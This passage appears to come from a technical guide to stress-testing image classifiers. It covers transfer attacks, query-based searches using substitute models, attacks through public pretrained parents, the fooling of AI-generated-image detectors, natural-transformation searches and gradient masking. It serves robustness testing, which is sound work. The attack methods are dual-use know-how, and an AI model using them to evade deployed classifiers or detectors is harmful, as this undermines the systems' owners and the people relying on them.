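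| Attack | ResNet-50 (the substitute) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer (ViT) | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

I-FGSM fooled the substitute twice as often as FGSM but transferred worse because it overfits, exploiting details of the ResNet-50 that other models don't share. The two strongest attacks in the table counter this by using more than one gradient per step. MEF searches for a change that keeps the loss high throughout its neighbourhood, and OPS combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image.

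Using several substitutes also helps. When Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks together instead of the ResNet-50 alone, errors rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on the ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin, another transformer.

In the last column of the table, even the weakest attacks score about 40% against the adversarially trained model. The benchmark counts every wrong answer, including those on images the classifier already got wrong before the attack, so most of that 40% is probably ordinary error. The figures are not attack success rates in the sense used here, and a tester should subtract the errors on the unaltered images before drawing conclusions about transfer.

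Newer attacks were also not always better in the benchmark. VMI-FGSM, from 2021, averaged 52.7% over all 13 models, including the substitute, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to comparisons against weak baselines.

Targeted transfer is much harder. The best targeted method, L2T, learns a combination of image transformations during the attack. It produced the chosen wrong class on 80.5% of images for VGG-16, 41.5% for the ViT and 0.2% for the adversarially trained model. Eight of the nine attacks that transform the input reached 0.2% or less on the adversarially trained model. The ninth, OPS, has a listed rate of 45.2% on that model but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. This reversal is strange enough that the 45.2% figure needs an independent check.

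A budget of 16/255 is four times the 4/255 that Djilani and colleagues use for ImageNet, so these rates are weak evidence about fainter changes. Wang and colleagues also warn that many studies test images with fractional colour values, and recommend saving each image as an ordinary file before testing transfer.

### Correcting the substitute with queries

A pure transfer attack does not adjust after a failure, whereas hybrid methods use the tested classifier's outputs to correct the substitute. Presenting a benchmark for such attacks in 2025, Brau, Pintor and colleagues describe the general pattern as a local attack on substitutes followed by refinement with queries. The methods differ in what they change in response to the queries.

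BASES uses queries to adjust the weights of an ensemble of substitute models. It builds an image that fools the weighted ensemble, queries the target with it, then adjusts the weights based on the target's output and builds a new image. With ten substitutes, the query search has only ten numbers to adjust, instead of one for every colour value in the image.

Two substitutes with gradients (1.5, 0.8) and (0.3, −0.6) are enough to show this on the toy classifier. Equal weights give an average of (0.9, 0.1), so the attack darkens both pixels and the first query returns a margin of 0.3. Raising the first substitute's weight to 0.7 changes neither sign, so the second query also returns 0.3. Raising the second substitute's weight to 0.7 instead gives (0.66, −0.18), which has the right signs, and the third query returns a misclassification.

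This efficiency also limits BASES, because it can reach only the image changes that some weighting of its substitutes produces. If every substitute lacks the relevant weakness, more queries won't help. When Djilani and colleagues doubled the number of queries against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget well above 4/255, the success rate of BASES rose only from 13.76% to 14.05%.

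TREMBA searches a learned space instead. The tester first trains a generator on the substitutes to turn a short list of numbers, the code, into a full-sized image change that tends to fool them. The query search then adjusts only the code. Most codes produce changes that already work on some model, whereas most random changes to an image do nothing useful. When the same test allowed twice the queries, TREMBA improved from 32.67% to 37.79%.

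*PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) presents two ways to improve an existing search with a substitute. TGEA is an evolutionary search whose first population has already evolved on the substitute, so it starts with candidates that have crossed a similar decision boundary. SGSA is a form of Square Attack that places its squares using the substitute's saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the substitute's output.

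On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both versions needed 30 to 60% fewer queries than searches without a substitute. TGEA had higher success rates, while SGSA needed fewer queries. Ntais and Avgerinos claim only that the two are competitive with the best existing hybrids, so the results are more useful for deciding whether to add a substitute to Square Attack than for choosing PriSM over another hybrid.

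### Robust and ordinary substitutes

Djilani and colleagues ran the same attacks with both ordinary and robust substitutes, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. GHOST, in the table below, attacks many randomly altered copies of a single substitute.

| Attack | Target | Success with ordinary substitutes | Success with robust substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.36% | 17.95% |
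| BASES | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| TREMBA | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 89.56% | 67.54% |
| GHOST | Robust Swin-L | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| BASES | Robust Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |

Robust substitutes lowered attack success by an average of 35 percentage points against the ordinary target but raised it by an average of 6.42 points against robust targets. Djilani and colleagues suggest that adversarial training removes the weaknesses that ordinary models share, so an attack on a robust model has to exploit other weaknesses, which other robust models are more likely to have.

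The tenfold gain for BASES on Swin-L is probably a favourable case, because the robust substitutes included Swin-B, a smaller model with the same architecture and training recipe as the target. Some of the gain may come from that resemblance rather than from robustness. The success rate also remained low, at about one image in eight.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, reached a different result for ordinary targets. They trained robust versions of 36 architectures and tested transfer with four small ones as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. They used the MIG attack, which follows gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered images, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer.

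| Substitute | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

In both studies, robust substitutes worked better against robust targets. Against ordinary targets, robust substitutes did slightly better in Awad and colleagues' study but far worse in Djilani and colleagues' study.

Different settings probably explain much of this. Awad and colleagues trained their models against changes of up to 2/255 and attacked with 16/255, eight times as much. These models were only mildly robust. Even a white-box attack of 5/255 cut the accuracy of the robust DenseNet121 from 63.5% to 8.1%. Djilani and colleagues used much more robust substitutes with a small attack budget, and say they did not study transfer between mildly robust models.

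Awad and colleagues also argue that changes aimed at recognisable parts of an object transfer better because many models use those parts. This is in tension with the explanation based on non-robust features. Their evidence is a few images, in which the robust DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs of an ostrich, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and background. The two explanations may both be true, with ordinary models relying on the same faint patterns and robust models on the same visible parts.

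A tester who doesn't know how the target was trained should therefore include both kinds of substitute. Models closely related to the target are also useful. Awad and colleagues found strong transfer between models of the same family that had no adversarial training, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201. If the target was fine-tuned, the model it started from is even more closely related to it.

### When the pretrained parent is public

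The pretrained parent shares the fine-tuned classifier's architecture and, at first, all its weights except those in the new final layer. If the developers froze most layers, those layers compute exactly the same features in both models. One of the ten explanations in *RobustBlack* also supports using the parent as a substitute: models whose knowledge carries over well to a new task, for example through fine-tuning, also tend to produce adversarial examples that transfer better.

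A test that uses the parent's gradients is black-box only with respect to the fine-tuned model. The tester has white-box access to the parent, and so to much of what the fine-tuned model computes. Someone who knows only the interface may be far less successful at attacking it, so the tester should disclose in the test report which parent they used.

#### Finding out which parent it was

A tester who doesn't know the parent may be able to identify it from predicted labels alone. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, do this with pairs of images. (This literature calls the parent the teacher and the fine-tuned classifier the student.)

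1. Collect candidate parents from public sources, along with some real images.
2. For each candidate and each real image x, start from uniform grey and adjust the pixels until the candidate's features match those of x. In symbols, find the image x′ that minimises ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂, where F gives the candidate's features.
3. Submit both images to the fine-tuned classifier and record whether their labels match.
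4. Choose the candidate with the largest share of matching pairs, or none if every share falls below a threshold.

This method has no perturbation budget, because x′ doesn't have to look like x. Another network usually represents the two images quite differently, so there is no particular reason to expect it to give them the same label. The tester builds all the pairs offline and can reuse them on other classifiers.

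A high share of matches is not proof by itself, because a classifier with two equally common labels would give unrelated images the same label about half the time. Chen and colleagues report high identification accuracy with few queries, and say that the method still works after fine-tuning changes some of the copied layers. An earlier version needed the classifier's scores.

#### Matching features between parent and student

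The tester can't run an ordinary attack on the parent, because its classes usually differ from the target's. An ImageNet model, for example, has no output for a particular traffic sign or a particular employee's face. The tester can instead attack the features, as Bolun Wang and colleagues did in work presented at USENIX Security in 2018. *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the attack.

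The tester takes a source image that the classifier labels correctly and a target image from the class that the altered source should be mistaken for. The tester then chooses an "attack layer" in the parent, ideally one where the developers kept all the layers up to that point frozen or nearly frozen. Using the parent's gradients, the tester alters the source image within the perturbation budget until its features at the attack layer are as close as possible to the target's. Every later layer works only from those features, so if they match exactly in the fine-tuned classifier, it must give both images the same output, whatever its final layers are.

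The attack needs neither the student's training data nor its weights, and one query is enough to check an example. Wu and colleagues assume, as in the 2018 work, that the tester can find the parent. The method can also cause untargeted errors.

#### How retraining changes the result

The match is exact only for the parent. Suppose the parent's layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes this to W + ΔW. If the altered source x′ and the target image t give the same features in the parent, their features in the fine-tuned model differ by

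ΔW(x′ − t).

This gap grows with the amount of retraining and also depends on how different the two inputs are. They remain different because x′ still looks like the source, not the target. LoRA leaves W unchanged, but its correction BA takes the place of ΔW in the formula, so the match can still fail.

Suppose each image has two pixels and a layer computes one feature, 3x₁ − x₂. The source image is (0.5, 0.5), with a feature of 1.0, and the target image is (0.7, 0.9), with a feature of 1.2. Changing each source pixel by 0.05, to (0.55, 0.45), raises the source's feature to 1.2, the same as the target's. The table shows what happens to this altered image when fine-tuning changes the layer's two weights and the new classifier puts its boundary halfway between source and target.

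| Weights after fine-tuning | Source | Altered source | Target | Share of the gap closed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1), frozen | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 100% | Error |
| (3.1, −0.8), lightly tuned | 1.15 | 1.345 | 1.45 | 65% | Error |
| (2, 1), heavily retrained | 1.50 | 1.55 | 2.30 | 6% | No error |

In a deep network, changing one layer also alters the input to the next, so retraining many layers can make the features differ substantially from the parent's even if each layer changes only a little. The number of retrained layers is only a rough guide to this difference, though, because full fine-tuning with tiny updates may leave the features closer to the parent's than heavy retraining of the last few layers would.

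An attack on an early layer is more likely to target features the developers left unchanged, but those features are still close to pixels, and a small change to an image of a cat can't make them match a bus's. Later features are easier to match but more likely to have changed. A tester who doesn't know where the retraining began can prepare one image for each of several layers and test each image with one query.

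Wu and colleagues' defence gives some indirect evidence that shared features matter. For each pair of classes, they removed the less active connections from a copy of the network and retrained it. Each input goes through the ordinary fine-tuned classifier, then through five pruned models chosen at random from those that cover the predicted class. If any of the five predicts a different class, the system rejects the input. In tests on face and traffic-sign recognition, this caught over 90% of the adversarial examples and reduced accuracy by less than 10%. But because one differing prediction among five was enough for a rejection, the detection rate doesn't show how well any single pruned model resists the attack.

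*Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) describes another approach, which needs no target image or knowledge of the new task. It computes a single change that the tester can add to any image, by increasing the activations in the parent's early layers. It targets these layers because fine-tuning tends to alter them least.

#### Detectors built on frozen backbones

The most direct recent measurements come from detectors that label an image as real or AI-generated. Developers often build these by freezing a large pretrained vision transformer, called the backbone, and training a small classification head on its features. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked such detectors with a two-stage method called SIAA, using knowledge of the backbone's weights but not of the head.

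1. Train a stand-in head on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. It learns to place each image's features near an encoded text that describes the image correctly as real or fake, and away from the opposite text.
2. Alter the image in 14 gradient steps, within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so that its features move away from the correct description and towards the wrong one.

Musso and colleagues compared SIAA with two simpler attacks. PGD-ViT uses no task data and pushes the backbone's features away from their original values. PGD-L adds a trained linear layer but no text. They used white-box PGD, which has access to the whole detector, as the reference. The test set had 9,000 generated and 1,000 real images, and the success rates cover only the images that the detector classified correctly before the attack.

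| Attack | CLIP backbone | Swin backbone | DINOv2 backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ViT | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| PGD-L | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| SIAA | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| White-box PGD | 100% | 100% | 62% |

Not knowing the head made almost no difference on two of the backbones. The paper's title overstates its results, though. Using only the backbone, PGD-ViT succeeded on about half of the images at best. The rest of the gain came from labelled examples of the task, which let the tester learn the direction in feature space that separates real images from fake ones.

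The same difference appears in the detectors' area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a random fake image a higher "fake" score than a random real one. The CLIP detector's AUC was 0.88 before the attacks. PGD-ViT reduced it to 0.54, close to guessing, while SIAA reduced it to 0.00, so the detector almost always gave the real image the higher "fake" score.

This comparison favoured the attack because the stand-in head used the same training data and image augmentation as the detector. Musso and colleagues report that success also stayed high with other datasets, other heads and few training examples. They attribute the lower rates on DINOv2 to smoother features, but white-box PGD also reached only 62% on DINOv2. A stronger white-box attack might find many more errors, so the 56% is not proof that a DINOv2 detector is safe on the remaining images.

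The detectors have two classes and a completely frozen backbone, which is the easiest case for an attack through the parent. Success rates could be much lower on a classifier with hundreds of classes and many retrained layers. If the parent's examples fail on it, the tester can still use them as starting points for a query search, since even an imperfect match between the two models may have brought the images close to the decision boundary.

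## Searching for failures among visible and natural image changes

A perturbation budget excludes most of the ways images vary in ordinary use. The camera tilts, the light fades, a branch hides part of an animal, or someone draws an object instead of photographing it. These changes keep the true label but alter pixel values by far more than a norm-based test allows.

The toy classifier can withstand small pixel changes to an image but fail when the image is mirrored. For a two-pixel image with values x₁ and x₂, its margin is 2x₁ − x₂. The image (0.9, 0.3) has a margin of 1.5, and no change within an L-infinity budget of 0.2 can bring it below 0.9. The mirror image, (0.3, 0.9), has a margin of −0.3, so the classifier gets it wrong, and finding this error takes only one query. The mirror image differs from the original by 0.6 in L-infinity norm.

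### Searching a few parameters

T(x, z) denotes the image x after a transformation with settings z, such as an angle and a shift. The tester now minimises m(T(x, z)) over the permitted range of z, which replaces the perturbation budget. The tester may have only two or three numbers to adjust, instead of hundreds of thousands of colour values.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) changed three variables, which were the rotation angle, up to 30 degrees either way, and the horizontal and vertical shifts, up to about 10% of the image size. With so few variables, a tester can try a grid of combinations. Their grid had 31 angles and five values for each shift, or 775 queries per image. They also tried ten random combinations per image, and a white-box search that followed the gradient for 200 steps. The table shows how accurate ordinary classifiers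 of the time remained under these searches.

| Search | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| White-box gradient search | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift fooled classifiers more often than a gradient search did, which almost never happens when the search is over pixels. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and shift and found many poor local maxima, where a gradient search gets stuck. The angles that fooled a classifier also fell in separate ranges, with correctly classified angles between them.

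If a share q of the permitted transformations causes an error, k random tries find at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With ten tries, that is 89% for q = 0.2 but only 10% for q = 0.01. Most images had only a few harmful transformations, which explains why the full grid found many more errors than ten guesses. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports only minor further drops in accuracy with an even finer grid of 7,500 transformations.

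Grid search becomes impractical with a few more parameters, since six parameters with ten values each make a million combinations. Evolutionary and Bayesian searches are much better suited to problems of this size than to whole images.

Robustness to small pixel changes gave little protection. The grid search reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on L-infinity adversarial examples from 80.2% to 6.0%. Cropping did not explain the errors either. Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around the ImageNet photographs so that nothing left the frame, and trained a classifier on these images. The grid search still reduced its accuracy from 73.6% to 15.4%.

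### Adaptive searches and fixed sets of images

An adaptive search uses the outputs so far to choose its next query. The grid and the ten random tries don't do this, but they still test several versions of each image and count the worst result. A benchmark of altered images usually tests one version at a time and reports the average error rate, which can be much lower than the share of images that fail on at least one version.

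*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) compares an adaptive search with random choice over combinations of simple transformations, including rotation, scaling and shear. A violation is an output change larger than a set threshold. On BLIP, a model that relates images to text, the adaptive search had a violation rate of 38.1% with scaling alone, against 2.9% for random choice. It also needed to combine fewer transformations, which makes the cause of a failure easier to identify.

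### Searching over editing instructions

Weather, background and material are harder to describe with a few numbers. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, describe them in words instead. Their method, Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA), searches over written instructions for an image editor. It needs the classifier's scores and allows at most 100 queries per image.

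1. A language model that can see images (Gemma 4 E4B) looks at the photograph, its true label and the results so far. It proposes three edits: one to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to the object's material or colour.
2. An image generator (FLUX.2) carries out each edit, and the tester queries the classifier with the results.
3. The edit with the lowest margin becomes the base. The search adds the other edits to it one at a time, and keeps each addition only if the margin falls further.
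4. The language model sees which proposal won and which lost, writes more specific versions of the winner, and avoids what the losers had in common.
5. When the classifier makes an error, the language model compares the edited image with the original. If it judges that the main object has changed or the edit looks implausible, the search continues with that objection added to its record.

Suppose the margins after the first three edits are 0.2 for fog, 0.4 for a snowy background and 0.5 for green paint. Fog becomes the base. Adding snow to fog lowers the margin to 0.05, so the search keeps both. Adding green paint then lowers it to −0.1, which is an error on the fifth query.

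Song and colleagues tested eight ImageNet classifiers on a set of 1,000 images. MCGAttack, in the last column, is an older query-based attack that first learns from substitute models. The query counts include only successful searches.

| Classifier | ASA success | ASA mean queries | MCGAttack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 49.4% |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 | 23.8% |
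| DeiT | 88.0% | 11.7 | 26.6% |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 11.2 | 32.1% |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | 20.9% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 95.9% | 7.8 | 44.3% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 97.7% | 6.1 | 52.8% |

The attacks are not directly comparable, because most of the older ones are limited to small perturbations, while ASA can change the whole scene. Still, the table shows that a handful of queries can be enough to find a failure when each one tests a large, meaningful change. The two adversarially trained classifiers failed most often, but they are also old networks, so their training may not be the reason.

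Some of the instructions also worked on other photographs. Song and colleagues applied the instructions found against Swin, unchanged, to 21,500 new images of the same classes, and Swin misclassified 36.7% of the edited images. That figure appears to include images that Swin would have misclassified without the edits. Instructions from a version of ASA without the three categories or the feedback led to a 27.5% error rate, so the categories and feedback account for only part of the 36.7%.

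The weakest part of the method is the fifth step, where a language model checks whether the original label is still correct. ImageNet has separate classes for the red fox and the Arctic fox, so an instruction to whiten a red fox's fur could change the correct label while leaving a plausible fox. Song and colleagues also report how similar the edited images are to the originals, but an edited image can closely resemble the original and still need a different label.

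### Fixed alterations across 36 models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a paper from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, compared far more classifiers but did not search. They applied the same kinds of alteration to 36 models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to about 22 billion images, and set no limit on the size of the change. There were six kinds:

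- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a semi-transparent pattern of circles over the image, at four opacities
- similar patterns of polygons, with varying shapes and spacing
- the main object cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- ImageNet-C, a collection of 19 corruptions such as blur, noise and fog, at five severities
- ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sketches, embroidery and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

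These alterations are fixed in advance or drawn at random, and none adapts to the classifier's outputs. The overall score is calculated by averaging the success rates within each kind of alteration, then averaging those results across the six kinds. DINOv2-G, a large model trained on unlabelled images, had the lowest overall score, at 10.3%. A summary table in the paper lists 8.7% because it leaves out ImageNet-R. Here are its results beside those of three other models.

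| Alteration | ResNet-50 | Swinv2-L | SigLIP2-SO400 | DINOv2-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour changes | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Circles | 80.4% | 9.5% | 35.9% | 13.4% |
| Polygons | 81.9% | 17.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| New backgrounds | 19.7% | 24.9% | 12.6% | 10.7% |
| Corruptions | 39.3% | 16.4% | 16.7% | 9.6% |
| Artistic renditions | 56.5% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 17.9% |
| Average of the six | 47.5% | 16.8% | 15.6% | 10.3% |

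The average in the bottom row hides large differences, so it would mislead someone choosing a model to classify drawings. SigLIP2 failed on artistic renditions less than a quarter as often as DINOv2-G, and Swinv2-L was more robust to the circles than either.

DINOv2-G's 10.3% is also far below its worst-case rate. The most opaque circles alone fooled it on 26.6% of the images it had classified correctly, so a search that picked the worst alteration for each image would fool it on at least that share.

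The figures for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R are approximations based on the drop in accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, and after the alteration it misclassifies 20 of those but correctly classifies 5 of the others. The true success rate is 20/80, or 25%, but accuracy falls only from 80% to 65%, so the approximation is 15/80, or about 19%. Where Zimmerli and colleagues could compute both, the approximation was too low by 3.1 percentage points on average.

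#### Training data and model size

Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the average success rate to the number of training images, x:

success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(x).

Ten times as much training data is therefore associated with a rate about 3.2 percentage points lower. The formula predicts a rate of about 30% for DINOv2-G, which was trained on 142 million images, so individual models can be far from the line.

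Larger models also tend to have more training data, and in this sample the correlation was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues included both in the same fit, a tenfold increase in data lowered the rate by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 12.53. Most of the apparent benefit of data in the simple fit may therefore be due to model size.

That doesn't prove that data hardly matters. Of two CLIP models with the same architecture and data-selection method, the one trained on 400 million images averaged 27.1% and the one trained on 2.5 billion averaged 24.3%. The difference is about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in images, close to the simple fit, though this is only one pair of models.

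Zimmerli and colleagues also argue that careful selection of data matters more than volume. SigLIP2-SO400 is almost exactly the size of DINOv2-G and had about 155 times as many training images, yet its average was higher. The two models' training methods differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data quality.

The most damaging mask was usually the same throughout a model family, so a tester can often choose which mask to try first from the classifier's family alone.

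#### Fine-tuning on masks

Zimmerli and colleagues then took a pretrained ResNet-50 and fine-tuned all its weights for three epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training set, with polygon masks on half of the images. They made three versions. One saw a single mask shape in one colour scheme, another saw the same shape in two colour schemes, and the third saw random shapes in both. (What ordinary fine-tuning does to robustness is a separate matter.)

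All three resisted mask shapes that were not used in their training. Attacks with five-sided and 20-sided polygons succeeded less than 16% of the time, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% on the original ResNet-50. All three also resisted a rotated mask and masks twice as opaque as those in training.

The version trained on one colour scheme did worse on the second, and all three did worse on a third scheme that none had seen. Training on varied masks helped somewhat. When both the shape and the colours were new, the version trained on random shapes did much better than the others. On unaltered images, the three versions scored between 75% and 77%, down from 80.0% for the original.

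A test that used only new shapes in familiar colours would have made these classifiers look robust to masks in general. The test images need to differ from the training images in more than one way.

### Whether the true label has survived

If the size of the change is not limited, someone has to check that the altered image still matches its label. Zimmerli and colleagues asked six people to sort images into ten easily distinguished classes. The test used 25 images at each of four opacities of one severe polygon mask. The models in the table chose from the same ten classes.

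| Opacity (out of 255) | People | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 fine-tuned on one mask | DINOv2-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 64 | 97.3% | 89.3% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| 96 | 96.0% | 52.1% | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| 128 | 93.3% | 26.2% | 87.2% | 86.5% |

People's accuracy stayed above 93% throughout, so the objects were still recognizable and the original ResNet-50's sharp drop in accuracy is a real failure. The paper claims that people consistently outperformed every model, but the fine-tuned ResNet-50 was more accurate than people at opacities of 64 and 96. People did better than it at 128, but their accuracy there is based on 150 answers, ten of them wrong.

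The check also covers only one mask and an easy task. With the same mask at its most opaque, DINOv2-B made errors on about 13% of the images when it had ten options, but the mask fooled it on 60.2% with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. People presumably also find it harder to tell dog breeds apart through the mask, so the original label may no longer hold for a human viewer on some of the images that fooled the model.

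Testers can use the definition in *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), which treats a label as preserved if the class most people choose is the same before and after the change. *SCOOTER* separately requires that the image not look altered, which matters for a hidden attack but not for a test with fog or masks.

Their own experiment measured only whether images looked altered. They showed 346 people real photographs and images from six attacks that change colours or redraw the scene, and people rated the images from all six attacks as clearly more altered than the real ones. The attack that people found least convincing had the best overall result on automatic quality scores. GPT-4o, a language model that can see images, was a better guide to people's ratings, but it rated only 29% of the images from the subtlest attack as "modified". Judging labels is a different task, but this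 result is a reason for caution about using a model for that too.

Checking the label directly is simpler. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three workers labelled each of 4,800 altered images from 12 classes, and the majority agreed with the original label on 99.2%. In a few of the images with altered style, the object had become unrecognisable or the workers chose the wrong class.

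The order of viewing matters because a person who has seen the original already knows the answer. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) therefore showed people the altered image first and asked how confident they were. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, that work found that some altered CIFAR-10 images fooled people too, even though the pixel changes were small. The usual assumption that a small budget preserves the label is therefore not always safe either.

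For an adaptive search, people need to judge the images on which the search succeeded rather than a random sample of everything it tried. A search that lowers the classifier's margin favours edits that really turn one class into another, because those edits are very effective at lowering it. If a search finds errors on 40% of images, and people judge that 15% of a random sample of those errors no longer show their original class, the corrected success rate is about 34%.

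## How far the results can be trusted

A stress test can miss errors, making a classifier look more robust than it is, or report more failures than the classifier would show under the conditions that matter to its owner. Missed errors are harder to notice, because a search that finds nothing looks the same whether the classifier is robust or the search was unsuitable.

### Gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but a model's gradients don't help to find them. The model may contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may behave randomly, so that its gradients differ each time they are computed. Or its gradients may vanish or explode during the computation.

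The toy classifier, with the margin m(d) = 0.5 + 2d₁ − d₂, has a vanishing gradient if its logits are multiplied by 100. The margin of the original image then rises from 0.5 to 50, and the probability of the wrong class falls to about 2 × 10⁻²². Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of the right class to exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) to exactly zero. A white-box attack that follows this gradient never changes the image. But the change (−0.2, +0.2) still causes an error, because multiplying the logits by a positive number doesn't change any label.

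Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on such effects. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. They also listed signs that a white-box test has run into masking:

- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack. A tester with the weights can do everything that a black-box tester can, so the gradient attack must be failing.
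- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many small steps.
- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient attack finds none.
- The success rate stays below 100% even with no limit on the size of the change, although the attack could then replace the whole image.
- The success rate doesn't rise when the perturbation budget does.

A black-box tester can look for a similar sign by comparing a score-based search with a label-only one. Scores reveal the label and more, so if the score-based search finds far fewer errors, the scores are probably misleading. On Rajhans and Khawarev's boosted trees, for example, the label-only HopSkipJump found many errors that the score-based ZOO missed.

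Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to make robustness tests more reliable. It runs two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses, a third gradient attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. If gradient masking defeats the first three, Square Attack can still find the error because it only compares the classifier's output scores. Djilani and colleagues note that Square Attack has beaten white-box gradient attacks on several benchmarks.

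Adversarial training can also mask gradients. According to Djilani and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues found that training on very small perturbations masked the gradients, but that their substitute attack got past the masking when they doubled its perturbation budget. Training on larger perturbations made the model more robust.

### What a search misses on hardened classifiers

When the gradients do work, a black-box search usually finds far fewer adversarial examples than a white-box attack. Djilani and colleagues measured this on nine models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The table gives attack success rates for five of those models. SignFlip uses only labels, and BASES combines queries with substitute models, which were ordinary models in this test.

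| Hardened classifier | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% | 2.36% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 2.83% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% | 2.35% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% | 1.16% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 1.26% |

On the ResNet-50, AutoAttack shows that errors exist for at least 43.84% of the images, so Square Attack missed at least 63% of the images that had one. On Swin-L it missed at least two thirds. Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 images correctly, and each attack succeeds on it as often as on the ResNet-50. A tester would report a robust accuracy of 67% using only SignFlip, 59% using only Square Attack, and 39% using AutoAttack.

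Part of the gap comes from the attack settings. Square Attack had one start and 1,000 queries per image, a tenth of the limit in many of the published tests, and a longer search would probably have found more adversarial images. But running the attacks that use substitute models for longer made little difference. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the number of search iterations for TREMBA on the ResNet-50, its success rate rose only from 3.56% to 5.24%. When they quadrupled the gradient steps that BASES takes on its substitutes, its success rate was 2.56%, slightly below the original figure.

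Across the seven models for which the paper tabulates both attacks, Square Attack found 32% to 41% as many errors as AutoAttack. Multiplying a black-box result by about three to correct for this gap would be a guess, because the seven models come from only two training recipes and the ratio would change with the query budget.

Models that resisted AutoAttack better mostly resisted the black-box attacks better too, and Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. The main exception was a classifier that blends a hardened model with an ordinary one. It had the lowest AutoAttack success rate of all nine models, at 25.48%, but BASES succeeded on 4.77% of its images, more than on any other hardened model. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model in the blend shares weaknesses with the ordinary substitutes. A developer who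 fine-tunes and then combines several models could create the same weakness without noticing it in a white-box test.

### What a comparison of 29 query attacks adds

A test's result can depend as much on the choice of search as on the classifier. Papers usually compare a new attack with a few older ones, on their own choice of classifiers and images, which makes results hard to compare across papers. For *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) rebuilt 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks in a shared codebase. They ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, each testing one attack on one classifier under one setting.

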